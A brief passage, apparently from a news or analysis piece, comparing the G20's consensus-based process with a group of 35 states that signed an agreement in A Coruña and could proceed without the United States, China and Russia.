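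The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and Russia, but it usually works by consensus, so any one of them could weaken the text. The 35 states that signed in A Coruña could go ahead without them.
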